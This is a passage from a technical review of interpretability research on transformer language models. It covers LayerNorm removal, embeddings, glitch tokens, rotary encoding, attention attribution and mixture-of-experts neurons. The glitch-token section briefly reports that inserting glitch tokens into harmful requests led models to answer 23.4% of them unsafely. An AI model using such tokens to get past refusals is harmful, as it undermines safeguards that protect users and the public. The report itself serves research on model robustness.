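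The models without normalization are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, that gap rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Losing the confidence neurons explains at most some of this. When Baroni and colleagues switched off the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 small that still had normalization, its entropy matched that of the model without normalization, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained.

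Kanavalau and colleagues describe another mechanism that could contribute to the overconfidence. With a final normalization layer, making the last vector longer doesn't change the logits, so it can't lower the loss. Without one, once the right token has the highest logit, a longer vector increases its lead and lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the logits up. Kanavalau and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that keeps the vector's length close to a fixed target. The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used only makes the lengths similar across positions, so they can still all grow together. Nobody seems to have tested whether this mechanism accounts for the overconfidence.

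### Larger and newer models

Baroni and colleagues concluded in 2025 that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The abstract of the version presented at ICLR in 2026, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without the layers. The experiments support only this narrower claim. They show that GPT-2 can learn to work without normalization, which leaves open how much the original model relies on it. The original model stops working when all its LayerNorm divisors are replaced with constants, and its confidence neurons act through the final divisor.

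The retrained models also differ internally from the originals, so researchers who use them as stand-ins need to check separately that any circuit they find also exists in the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token normally grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without normalization, it stays between roughly 300 and 500, like the vectors at other positions.

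Later work has not gone beyond 1.5 billion parameters. Somani worked at the scale of GPT-2 small, and Kanavalau and colleagues stopped at GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues' ICLR slides list three open questions: whether removing layer normalization works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, why the resulting models are overconfident, and what makes the process unstable. Exploding gradients sometimes ruined their runs, and the larger models needed expensive tuning. Another option is to train without normalization from the start. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the normalization layers with a function of the form tanh(αx), applied to each entry separately. This works well in several kinds of models, but tanh is also nonlinear, so exact attribution still isn't possible.

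Normalization may be harder to remove in some architectures. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) studies models that run the same block repeatedly. In these models, the larger the activations get, the less a given change in them affects the block's output. This damping makes small disturbances eventually die out near the stable states Buehlmaier checked. Replacing the normalization's divisor with a constant would remove the damping.

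Most current open models use RMSNorm, which is probably not an obstacle in itself. Kanavalau and colleagues removed it completely from models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, and the loss rose by 0.8% to 1.8%. The extra normalization in newer designs is more of a problem. Gemma 2 also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so dividing an attention block's contribution among its heads requires holding a second divisor fixed. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize the queries and keys inside each head, which limits how large the attention scores can become. None of these removal experiments included models with either design.

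## Token embeddings, unembeddings and position encodings

The residual stream starts at the embedding matrix and ends at the unembedding matrix. Each matrix holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final, normalized residual stream.

In GPT-2 small, the embedding and unembedding matrices each have 50,257 × 768 entries, or 38.6 million. The model uses the same numbers for both, which is called weight tying, so they count only once toward its total of about 124 million parameters and make up the 31% mentioned earlier. With separate matrices, the model would have 163 million parameters, 47% of them in the two matrices. The share shrinks as models grow. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and a stream of 5,376 numbers for Google's Gemma 4 31B, so one matrix has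 1.4 billion parameters, just under 5% of the model's 30.7 billion.

When a model's embeddings and unembeddings are tied, the same vector represents a token at the input and scores it as a prediction at the output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that tied matrices resemble the unembeddings of comparable untied models more than their embeddings, because gradients from the output side dominate early in training. Scaling up the input gradients reduced this bias. The early layers of tied models also contributed less effectively to the residual stream. Because of the bias, findings about the embeddings of GPT-2 small, which ties its weights, may mostly reflect their role in scoring predictions.

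### The logit lens

Researchers use the unembedding mainly to read other parts of the model. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix U to the stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = U · norm(h_ℓ)

The result shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In the Mary sentence, "Mary" should rise toward the top of the predictions after the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 write to the residual stream.

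The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent the upcoming prediction in the same directions as the last layer. This assumption often fails early in the model, so a variant called the tuned lens trains a separate linear correction for each layer. The logit lens also misses almost everything in directions that the unembedding discards, such as the ones confidence neurons write to.

### How glitch tokens came to light

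Some tokens are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in the training text, so their embeddings get little training. These glitch tokens can cause erratic outputs. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found them by accident while clustering GPT token embeddings. Tokens with related meanings grouped together, but the same odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up among the tokens nearest the cluster centers. Many of their embeddings were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, rather than having the smallest norms, as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed.

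When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then put every token into a "please repeat" prompt for a GPT-3 model. This left a few thousand candidates, which they narrowed to 374 by having ChatGPT repeat them in lists of 50. About 241 of these were word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The other 133 or so produced stranger results, such as stalling, claims not to have heard, spelled-out unrelated words and insults to the user.

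The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Developers build the vocabulary first, usually by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent adjacent pairs into longer tokens. They then train the model on more heavily filtered text. Commenters under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upward, one number per comment. The members' usernames appeared often enough to become tokens, and the developers probably removed the comments before training.

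### Detecting them from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a detection method. It relies on the fact that training treats the two matrices differently. At each position, gradient descent changes the output vector uᵢ of token i by

−η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where h is the final stream, pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, yᵢ is 1 if the token was correct and 0 otherwise, and η is the learning rate. For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from h. All such tokens move away from the same vectors and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of a few tokens known to be unused and rank every other token by its cosine distance from that average.

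When a model's embedding and unembedding matrices are untied, a token's embedding gets no gradient from text that doesn't contain the token. The embedding keeps its small starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training includes weight decay, so a small norm is a sign that the token was undertrained. This helps explain why the search for small norms failed in GPT-2, which ties the two matrices.

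Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts designed to make the model repeat a token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. They could check the method on OLMo because its training data is public. The indicators tracked how often each token occurred in that data, over frequencies spanning ten orders of magnitude. Testing all of OLMo's tokens turned up 191 failures, about nine in ten of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

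| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Qwen | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The first four rows support the mismatch explanation. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the same text they trained the model on, and the model has very few glitch tokens. OLMo uses that tokenizer with different training text and has many more. GPT-J likewise has three times as many as GPT-2 XL, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

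### Recent models

Open models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten of them, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. In each model, between 7% and 10% of the vocabulary failed a simple repetition test, for example 16,884 of 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Adding spelling and character-counting tests raised the failure rate to between 12% and 20%.

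The test behind these figures is much looser, so they don't show that the problem has grown since 2024. Tang and colleagues count any inexact copy as a failure, and they found 11,733 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. One of their examples, "rastructure", is a word fragment that looks more like "bsite" than " SolidGoldMagikarp". *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also tests whether models can repeat tokens, and reports that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the tokens in real datasets. Tokens that common in real text are unlikely to be rare in training, so the wider definition must include many failures caused by something other than rarity.

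Evidence on closed models is more limited. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight model to pick out suspect tokens for GPT-5, which has the same tokenizer. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people". Many of the suspect tokens had unusually large norms rather than small ones, and a commenter objected that norm mixes several factors. Tang and colleagues also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a report about Claude Opus 5, but it describes a different problem, the model's response to an unfinished prompt.

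Repair experiments help locate the fault. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, which fixed 85% of failures. The text had not changed, so the failures came from the token's own vector. An earlier method that blends the token's embedding with those of normal neighbors fixed 58%, and one that corrects activations in later feed-forward layers fixed 25%. This suggests that the failures are easier to fix at the input than in later layers, although the methods also differ in other ways. Glitch tokens affect refusals too. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, and replacing the tokens reduced this to 6.1%.

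### Numbers

Well-trained embeddings have structure that later layers can use. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) examined the embeddings of 521 number tokens. Each embedding coordinate has one value per number, and these values form a curve that a Fourier transform can split into waves. A few waves account for most of the pattern. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it carries the last digit for later layers to use.

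This structure resembles the angles that small transformers learned for modular arithmetic, but it comes from ordinary pretraining. It also affects performance. Models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pretrained ones, and giving them only the pretrained number embeddings closed the gap. Few studies have tested an embedding matrix's contribution this directly.

### Assembling words from pieces

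Tokenizers split many words into pieces, so a model has to combine the pieces before it can use the words' meaning. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts an early clue, a neuron that responded to "Libertarian" although the model received the word as "Libert" and "arian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps by which Llama 2 7B assembles a word from its pieces. They took words that have their own token, split each into two tokens, and used cosine similarity near the end of the model to compare the residual stream at the second piece with the stream for the intact word. "po" + "or" came close to "poor" (0.91), while "err" + "or" did not reach "error" (0.48). When the match was closer, the model's top next-token prediction was more often the same as for the intact word,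 78% of the time in the best-matched fifth of words against 24% in the worst-matched fifth.

Pairs like these allow a clean patching experiment because the second piece is identical, so any difference must arrive through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap on average. Three heads accounted for most of this effect. Busigin and Pinter then used pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward layer's output closed 53%. So attention brings over information about the first piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the second.

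When Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up or down, the match changed smoothly, with no threshold. They take this as evidence against accounts in which the layer looks up a stored word, and they count *From Tokens to Words* (2024) among these. But that paper describes a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors, which is easier to reconcile with a smooth response.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned position vectors, like GPT-2, took 5 to 10. No other property they checked, including size, tokenizer and training data, separated the two groups. They suggest, but have not tested, that a rotary head can find the preceding token in one step, whereas models with learned position vectors must first compute relative position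 from absolute positions.

### How rotary position encoding works

Most current open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), in which every attention head rotates its queries and keys just before comparing them. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas GPT-2 adds position vectors to it.

The head divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates, and each pair is an arrow in a plane. Suppose a query's arrow has length |q| and angle α, and the matching key's has length |k| and angle β. The model turns the query at position i by i·g and the key at position j by j·g, where g is a fixed speed for that pair. The pair then adds this to the match score:

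|q| |k| cos(α − β + (i − j)·g)

With rotary encodings, position affects the attention score only through the distance i − j between two tokens. The head sums the contributions of all its pairs of dimensions, each of which rotates at its own speed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard range as 1 radian per token for the fastest pair down to about 1/10,000 for the slowest. If a pair's query and key vectors have length 1 and are aligned before rotation, the fastest pair's contribution drops from 1 to 0.54 at a distance of one token and to −0.99 at three. The slowest pair still contributes about 0.995 at a distance of 1,000.

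A fast pair can therefore pick out an exact distance. If the query's arrow starts 1 radian behind the key's, the fastest pair contributes 1 for the preceding token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. Longer arrows widen this gap as much as needed. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without position encoding cannot pick out an exact distance, and they found heads in Gemma 7B that work almost this way.

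### What the fast and slow pairs do

Barbero and colleagues measured the length of each pair of query or key coordinates that RoPE rotates in Gemma 7B. On average, the slowest-rotating pairs were by far the longest, while the fast pairs mattered mainly in a few positional heads, especially in the first and last layers. They concluded that slow pairs carry meaning, since the distance between tokens hardly affects them. They also argued against the common view that RoPE is useful because it weakens attention to distant tokens. RoPE does this when queries and keys are constant vectors, but when they are random, the expected attention score is zero at every distance.

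Length only limits how much a pair can contribute, so later work used interventions. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) controlled which frequencies small models could use, and this determined whether heads succeeded at tasks about position or tasks about content. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) studied heads that retrieve facts from long texts, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the slow pairs to zero destroyed recall, but zeroing the fast pairs, random pairs or the pairs with the longest arrows did not, which suggests that length is an unreliable guide to importance. However, zeroing a pair removes its content as well as its rotation, so the result shows that the slow pairs hold the information these heads match on, but not that the heads need that information to be rotated.

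The slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions may not need to rotate at all. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotating the slowest quarter of pairs, and perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. Leaving three quarters unrotated raised it to 4.530. Google has since left the same share unrotated in the Gemma 4 layers that attend to the whole context, according to *Gemma 4* (2026). Those layers handle up to 256,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in the experiment, and even slow rotations add up over such distances.

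*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) isolated the rotation more precisely. The cosine in the formula above expands into two terms, and only the one with sin((i − j)·g) distinguishes a step back from a step forward. Without it, the previous-token pair in the example would favor the current token. Removing this term from one head at a time changed a model's induction score by less than 0.01 for 92% to 99% of heads. A few heads had large effects, notably previous-token heads in the middle layers, which record the token before each position for induction heads to search.

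### What remains unstudied

Researchers have studied the embedding and unembedding matrices themselves extensively, but have paid less attention to what happens between them. Word vectors were a major research subject years before the transformer, and a large share of interpretability papers use the unembedding through the logit lens or direct logit attribution. Glitch-token research mostly compares inputs with outputs, and has not traced how the middle layers turn a barely trained vector into "distribute". Word assembly is the best-understood case, but the method for studying it needs a single-token version of the word for comparison. Most rare names and technical terms, the words that most need assembling, have no such version.

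Position encodings are more clearly neglected. In GPT-2, where researchers worked out the best-known circuits, position is part of the residual stream, so patching can move it. In a rotary model, a residual stream vector patched from position 5 into position 9 gets the rotation for position 9, so the patch doesn't test the encoding. Testing it requires intervening inside the attention heads, which researchers have done for only a few behaviors. The difference in depth that Busigin and Pinter found is the best hint that the encoding shapes whole circuits, but confirming this would require models that differ only in how they encode position.

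## How attention patterns are formed

Attention is the best-studied part of the transformer, but the most detailed maps of what happens inside language models leave out half of what an attention head does. A head has two jobs, each with its own pair of weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which tokens it attends to. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies from them. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, after normalization, then

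score of j for i = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where d is the length of the query vector and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the softmax produces from the scores. In a name mover head, the query-key half selects "Mary" and the value-output half copies the name.

### How attribution graphs are built

An attribution graph shows how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version at Anthropic. This version relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward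 outputs of that layer and all later ones.

They build a graph in four steps:

1. Train the transcoder on the model's activations. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Substitute it for the feed-forward layers, which gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
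3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only on this prompt.
4. Calculate the edges and remove the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behavior explained by 20%.

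Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the rest of the computation linear. If every attention weight Aᵢⱼ is a constant, a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, so doubling a feature's activation doubles what the head passes on from it. An edge is then the source feature's activation times a constant, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. If the weights could change, the source feature would also alter where the head attends, and that effect would pass through the nonlinear softmax.

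### What the fixed patterns hide

The drawback is that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the "Aunt Sally" example of induction. In Haiku's graph, features for "Sally" at the name's first appearance feed directly into the prediction "Sally", but the graph doesn't show that the model attended to that name because it followed "Aunt". Earlier work on small models had explained this step, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method could be considered a step backward here.

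The missing step is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer to features on the tokens after the label "B" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

The Mary sentence would probably be another case, because the name movers favor "Mary" only after earlier heads change their queries, and a graph with fixed attention would omit that effect.

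### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The missing half can be recovered because an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear: it is linear in the query token's vector when the key token's vector is fixed, and the other way round. If a sparse autoencoder writes each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from each token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the full expansion, which has the form

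score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key token, and wᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions. In practice, the formula also has terms for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Suppose a name mover at "to" compares its query with the key at "John". The features and numbers here are invented:

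| Feature at "to" | Feature at "John" | Activations | wᵢⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a name comes next | person's name | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| John is repeated | the name John | 2 and 1 | −1 | −2 |

If all other terms are zero, the score at "John" is −0.5. At "Mary", the first pair contributes the same 1.5 and the second contributes nothing, so the score is 1.5. If these were the only two positions, the softmax would give "Mary" 88% of the attention and "John" 12%. Without the negative pair, each would get 50%.

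The share of attention "John" receives depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If "Mary" had scored −3, "John" would have received 92% with the same score of −0.5. The number of terms in a score also grows quickly with the number of active features. With 100 active features at each token, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 terms.

### What the pairs revealed

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this decomposition to Haiku four months after *Circuit Tracing*. Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge in a graph. Chains of heads can link features several layers apart, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, features separated by five attention layers have about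 370,000 possible paths between them, counting those that skip layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then divides into one contribution per head, plus the parts that pass through the feed-forward layer or straight along the residual stream.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They intervened on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that backup heads normally compensate.

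For the multiple-choice question, the heads generally tended to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the context required choosing between options. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the feature's role by suppressing it on option B and adding it to A or C. They could not fully trace how the model computed the feature, because reconstruction errors obscured its inputs from other tokens.

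Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, in a second prompt, whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. There was no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question. The features these heads read at "banana" differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the two answers. The important difference was which heads were attending, and an analysis that treats attention patterns as fixed cannot explain that. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

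These interventions provide evidence for the explanations, but they cover only a handful of prompts in one model. The method explains attention scores one position at a time, so researchers still have to look by hand for why a head did not attend elsewhere. The feature pairs also miss the effect of rotary position encoding, and Kamath and colleagues left open how position affects the induction example. Because the method drops the transcoders, attributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt under study.

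### From single prompts to whole heads

Explaining what a head does on one prompt does not show what it does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces a tool that combines feature pairs with a head's attention patterns across a large dataset. One head in Haiku was already known to measure line length by attending between line breaks. It turned out to also link the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The feature pairs for individual years had seemed to explain how the head links year tokens, but they did not reveal this cutoff.

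A second head attends to places that do not belong with the others. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In one passage the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", which would seem like noise to anyone looking only at the tokens. The feature pairs showed that the head did this because an earlier head had copied features about Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

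### Other ways to take attention apart

Some methods for finding structure in queries and keys don't use a sparse autoencoder. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) collect query-key pairs that match on a chosen feature and pairs that do not. They average the products of query and key entries in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference shows which directions the attention head uses to match that feature.

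Researchers applied this method to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick items of a requested category, such as fruit, from a list. Each of the five categories tested needed one direction. Swapping the keys' components along these directions moved part of the attention from one category to another. The researchers also studied prompts that place objects in labeled boxes and then ask where one of them is. The heads matched partly on the object's place in the list, which took 2 or 3 dimensions, and partly on its identity, which took 9 or 10. Swapping both moved most of the attention. The method's main limitation is that researchers must know in advance which feature they are looking for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find unexpected ones.

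In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also search for low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) use singular value decomposition to split each head's matrices into independent directions, then learn which ones a task needs. They found several overlapping functions inside single heads, including the name movers, so even the best-known heads may be too coarse a unit of analysis.

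A more ambitious approach replaces the attention layer, as transcoders replace the feed-forward layer. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, uses thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction, with only a few active at once. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that these heads include cleaner and more specific versions of known types, such as induction heads. Many of Lorsa's parameters ended up unused, but *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced the number of unused parameters by starting training from the original heads' weights and the directions those heads use.

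Luger and colleagues raise two objections to designs of this kind. First, a behavior such as copying any repeated word needs many output directions, so the method splits it into many pieces. Second, each small head's output is simple, but its query-key half can be as complicated as before.

### Training models to attend to less

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate on every link between two tokens in a head. Each gate is open or shut, and its chance of being open depends on the match between query and key. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. A shut gate lets no information through, whereas a penalty on ordinary softmax weights would leave many small weights that still carry some.

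GPT-2 small kept only 0.22% of its links, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 before. OLMo 7B kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 before. When the task was to copy a string of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer, down from 61. Across all the tasks, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

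Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. Draye and colleagues needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads to account for 90% of an edge in GPT-2's graphs, and the computation took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of those five heads responded to features for both "opposite" and "large", much as Kamath and colleagues had found for a French version of the prompt in Haiku.

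A circuit found in the retrained model may not exist in the original, as is also true when normalization is removed. Draye and colleagues trained on short texts, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so their results provide little evidence about attention over long documents.

### How much of the gap remains

Researchers can now ask which features made a particular head attend from one token to another, and test the answer. The tools for doing this are no longer confined to Anthropic. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the website Neuronpedia can generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with Lorsa and list the feature pairs behind each attention node.

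Many new studies still hold attention fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), *ADAG* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) all do so when they trace circuits in language models. *DifFRACT* does the same for an image model and leaves explaining attention to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

Attention also lacks an equivalent of the transcoder, a set of simple units that reproduces a whole layer and that researchers can interpret one by one. It is unclear what such units would look like. Many researchers suspect that some behaviors are spread across several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model. They suggest starting smaller, by splitting the line-length head into three heads that each do one of its jobs and checking that the three together reproduce the original.

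## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models represent

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models could be easier to interpret than dense ones if each expert had a recognizable function. Researchers disagree about whether experts have such functions, and about whether the best unit to study is the neuron, the expert or the path a token takes through experts in successive layers.

### How an MoE layer works

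Each expert is a small feed-forward network with its own neurons. Let x be the normalized residual stream at one position. The layer processes it in three steps:

1. The router scores each expert i with a learned vector rᵢ: sᵢ = rᵢ · x.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and applies a softmax to those scores, which gives weights gᵢ that sum to one.
3. The layer runs only those experts and adds up their weighted outputs: y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

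If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, only the first two run, with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Some routers instead apply the softmax before selecting experts, and some models add shared experts that process every token. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128.

The layer's output y is a sum, so its contribution to the residual stream splits into one term per selected expert, much as an attention block's contribution splits into one term per head. This lets researchers apply direct logit attribution to individual experts.

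### Neurons inside experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tests whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models. The researchers compared six MoE and six dense models on 58 concepts, such as adverbs, LaTeX subscripts and import statements in code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. In every expert and every dense feed-forward layer, they picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples. They then trained probes to detect the concept from only those neurons, using between 1 and 64 of them. If a probe needs only one neuron, the concept has something close to a neuron of its own.

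Herbst and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true examples it detects). Probes on MoE models often came close to their best score with a single neuron, whereas probes on dense models did much worse with one neuron than with many. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of parameters. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. They concluded that sparse routing, rather than model size, makes neurons less polysemantic.

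However, the study's design favors MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported only the best-scoring expert or dense layer in the whole model, and an MoE model has far more candidates. They also scored each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, which leaves fewer test tokens per candidate. The table shows both effects, assuming the router spreads tokens evenly.

| Model | Share of experts that run | Candidates per concept | Test tokens per candidate |
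|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1/4 | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1/8 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1/16 | 6,144 | 78 |

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% will score above 90% on 78 test tokens about once in 140 tries, but almost never on 1,250. Both columns also change with routing sparsity, so chance alone would produce some of the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3.

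Scoring each expert only on the tokens routed to it may matter more. The 5,000 tokens are half examples and half non-examples, but the tokens that reach a particular expert may not be evenly split. If 90% of them are LaTeX subscripts, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. The score would then reflect the router's behavior rather than the neuron's. Subscripts routed to other experts also don't count as misses. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router already acts as a coarse filter, and they see this as a reason to measure each expert on its own tokens.

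The study matched models by active parameters, used the OLMo pair to rule out total size as the explanation, and tested on tokens the probes had not seen in training. None of these controls corrects for the number of candidates or the changed balance of examples. A simple check would be to shuffle the concept labels within each expert's tokens and see how high the best expert still scores. Even with this check, the best neuron for a concept is weak evidence about a typical neuron, and a neuron that detects subscripts may also respond to things missing from the test set. The study therefore shows that MoE models contain some very good single-neuron detectors, but not that expert neurons in general are close to monosemantic.

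### Why routing might separate concepts

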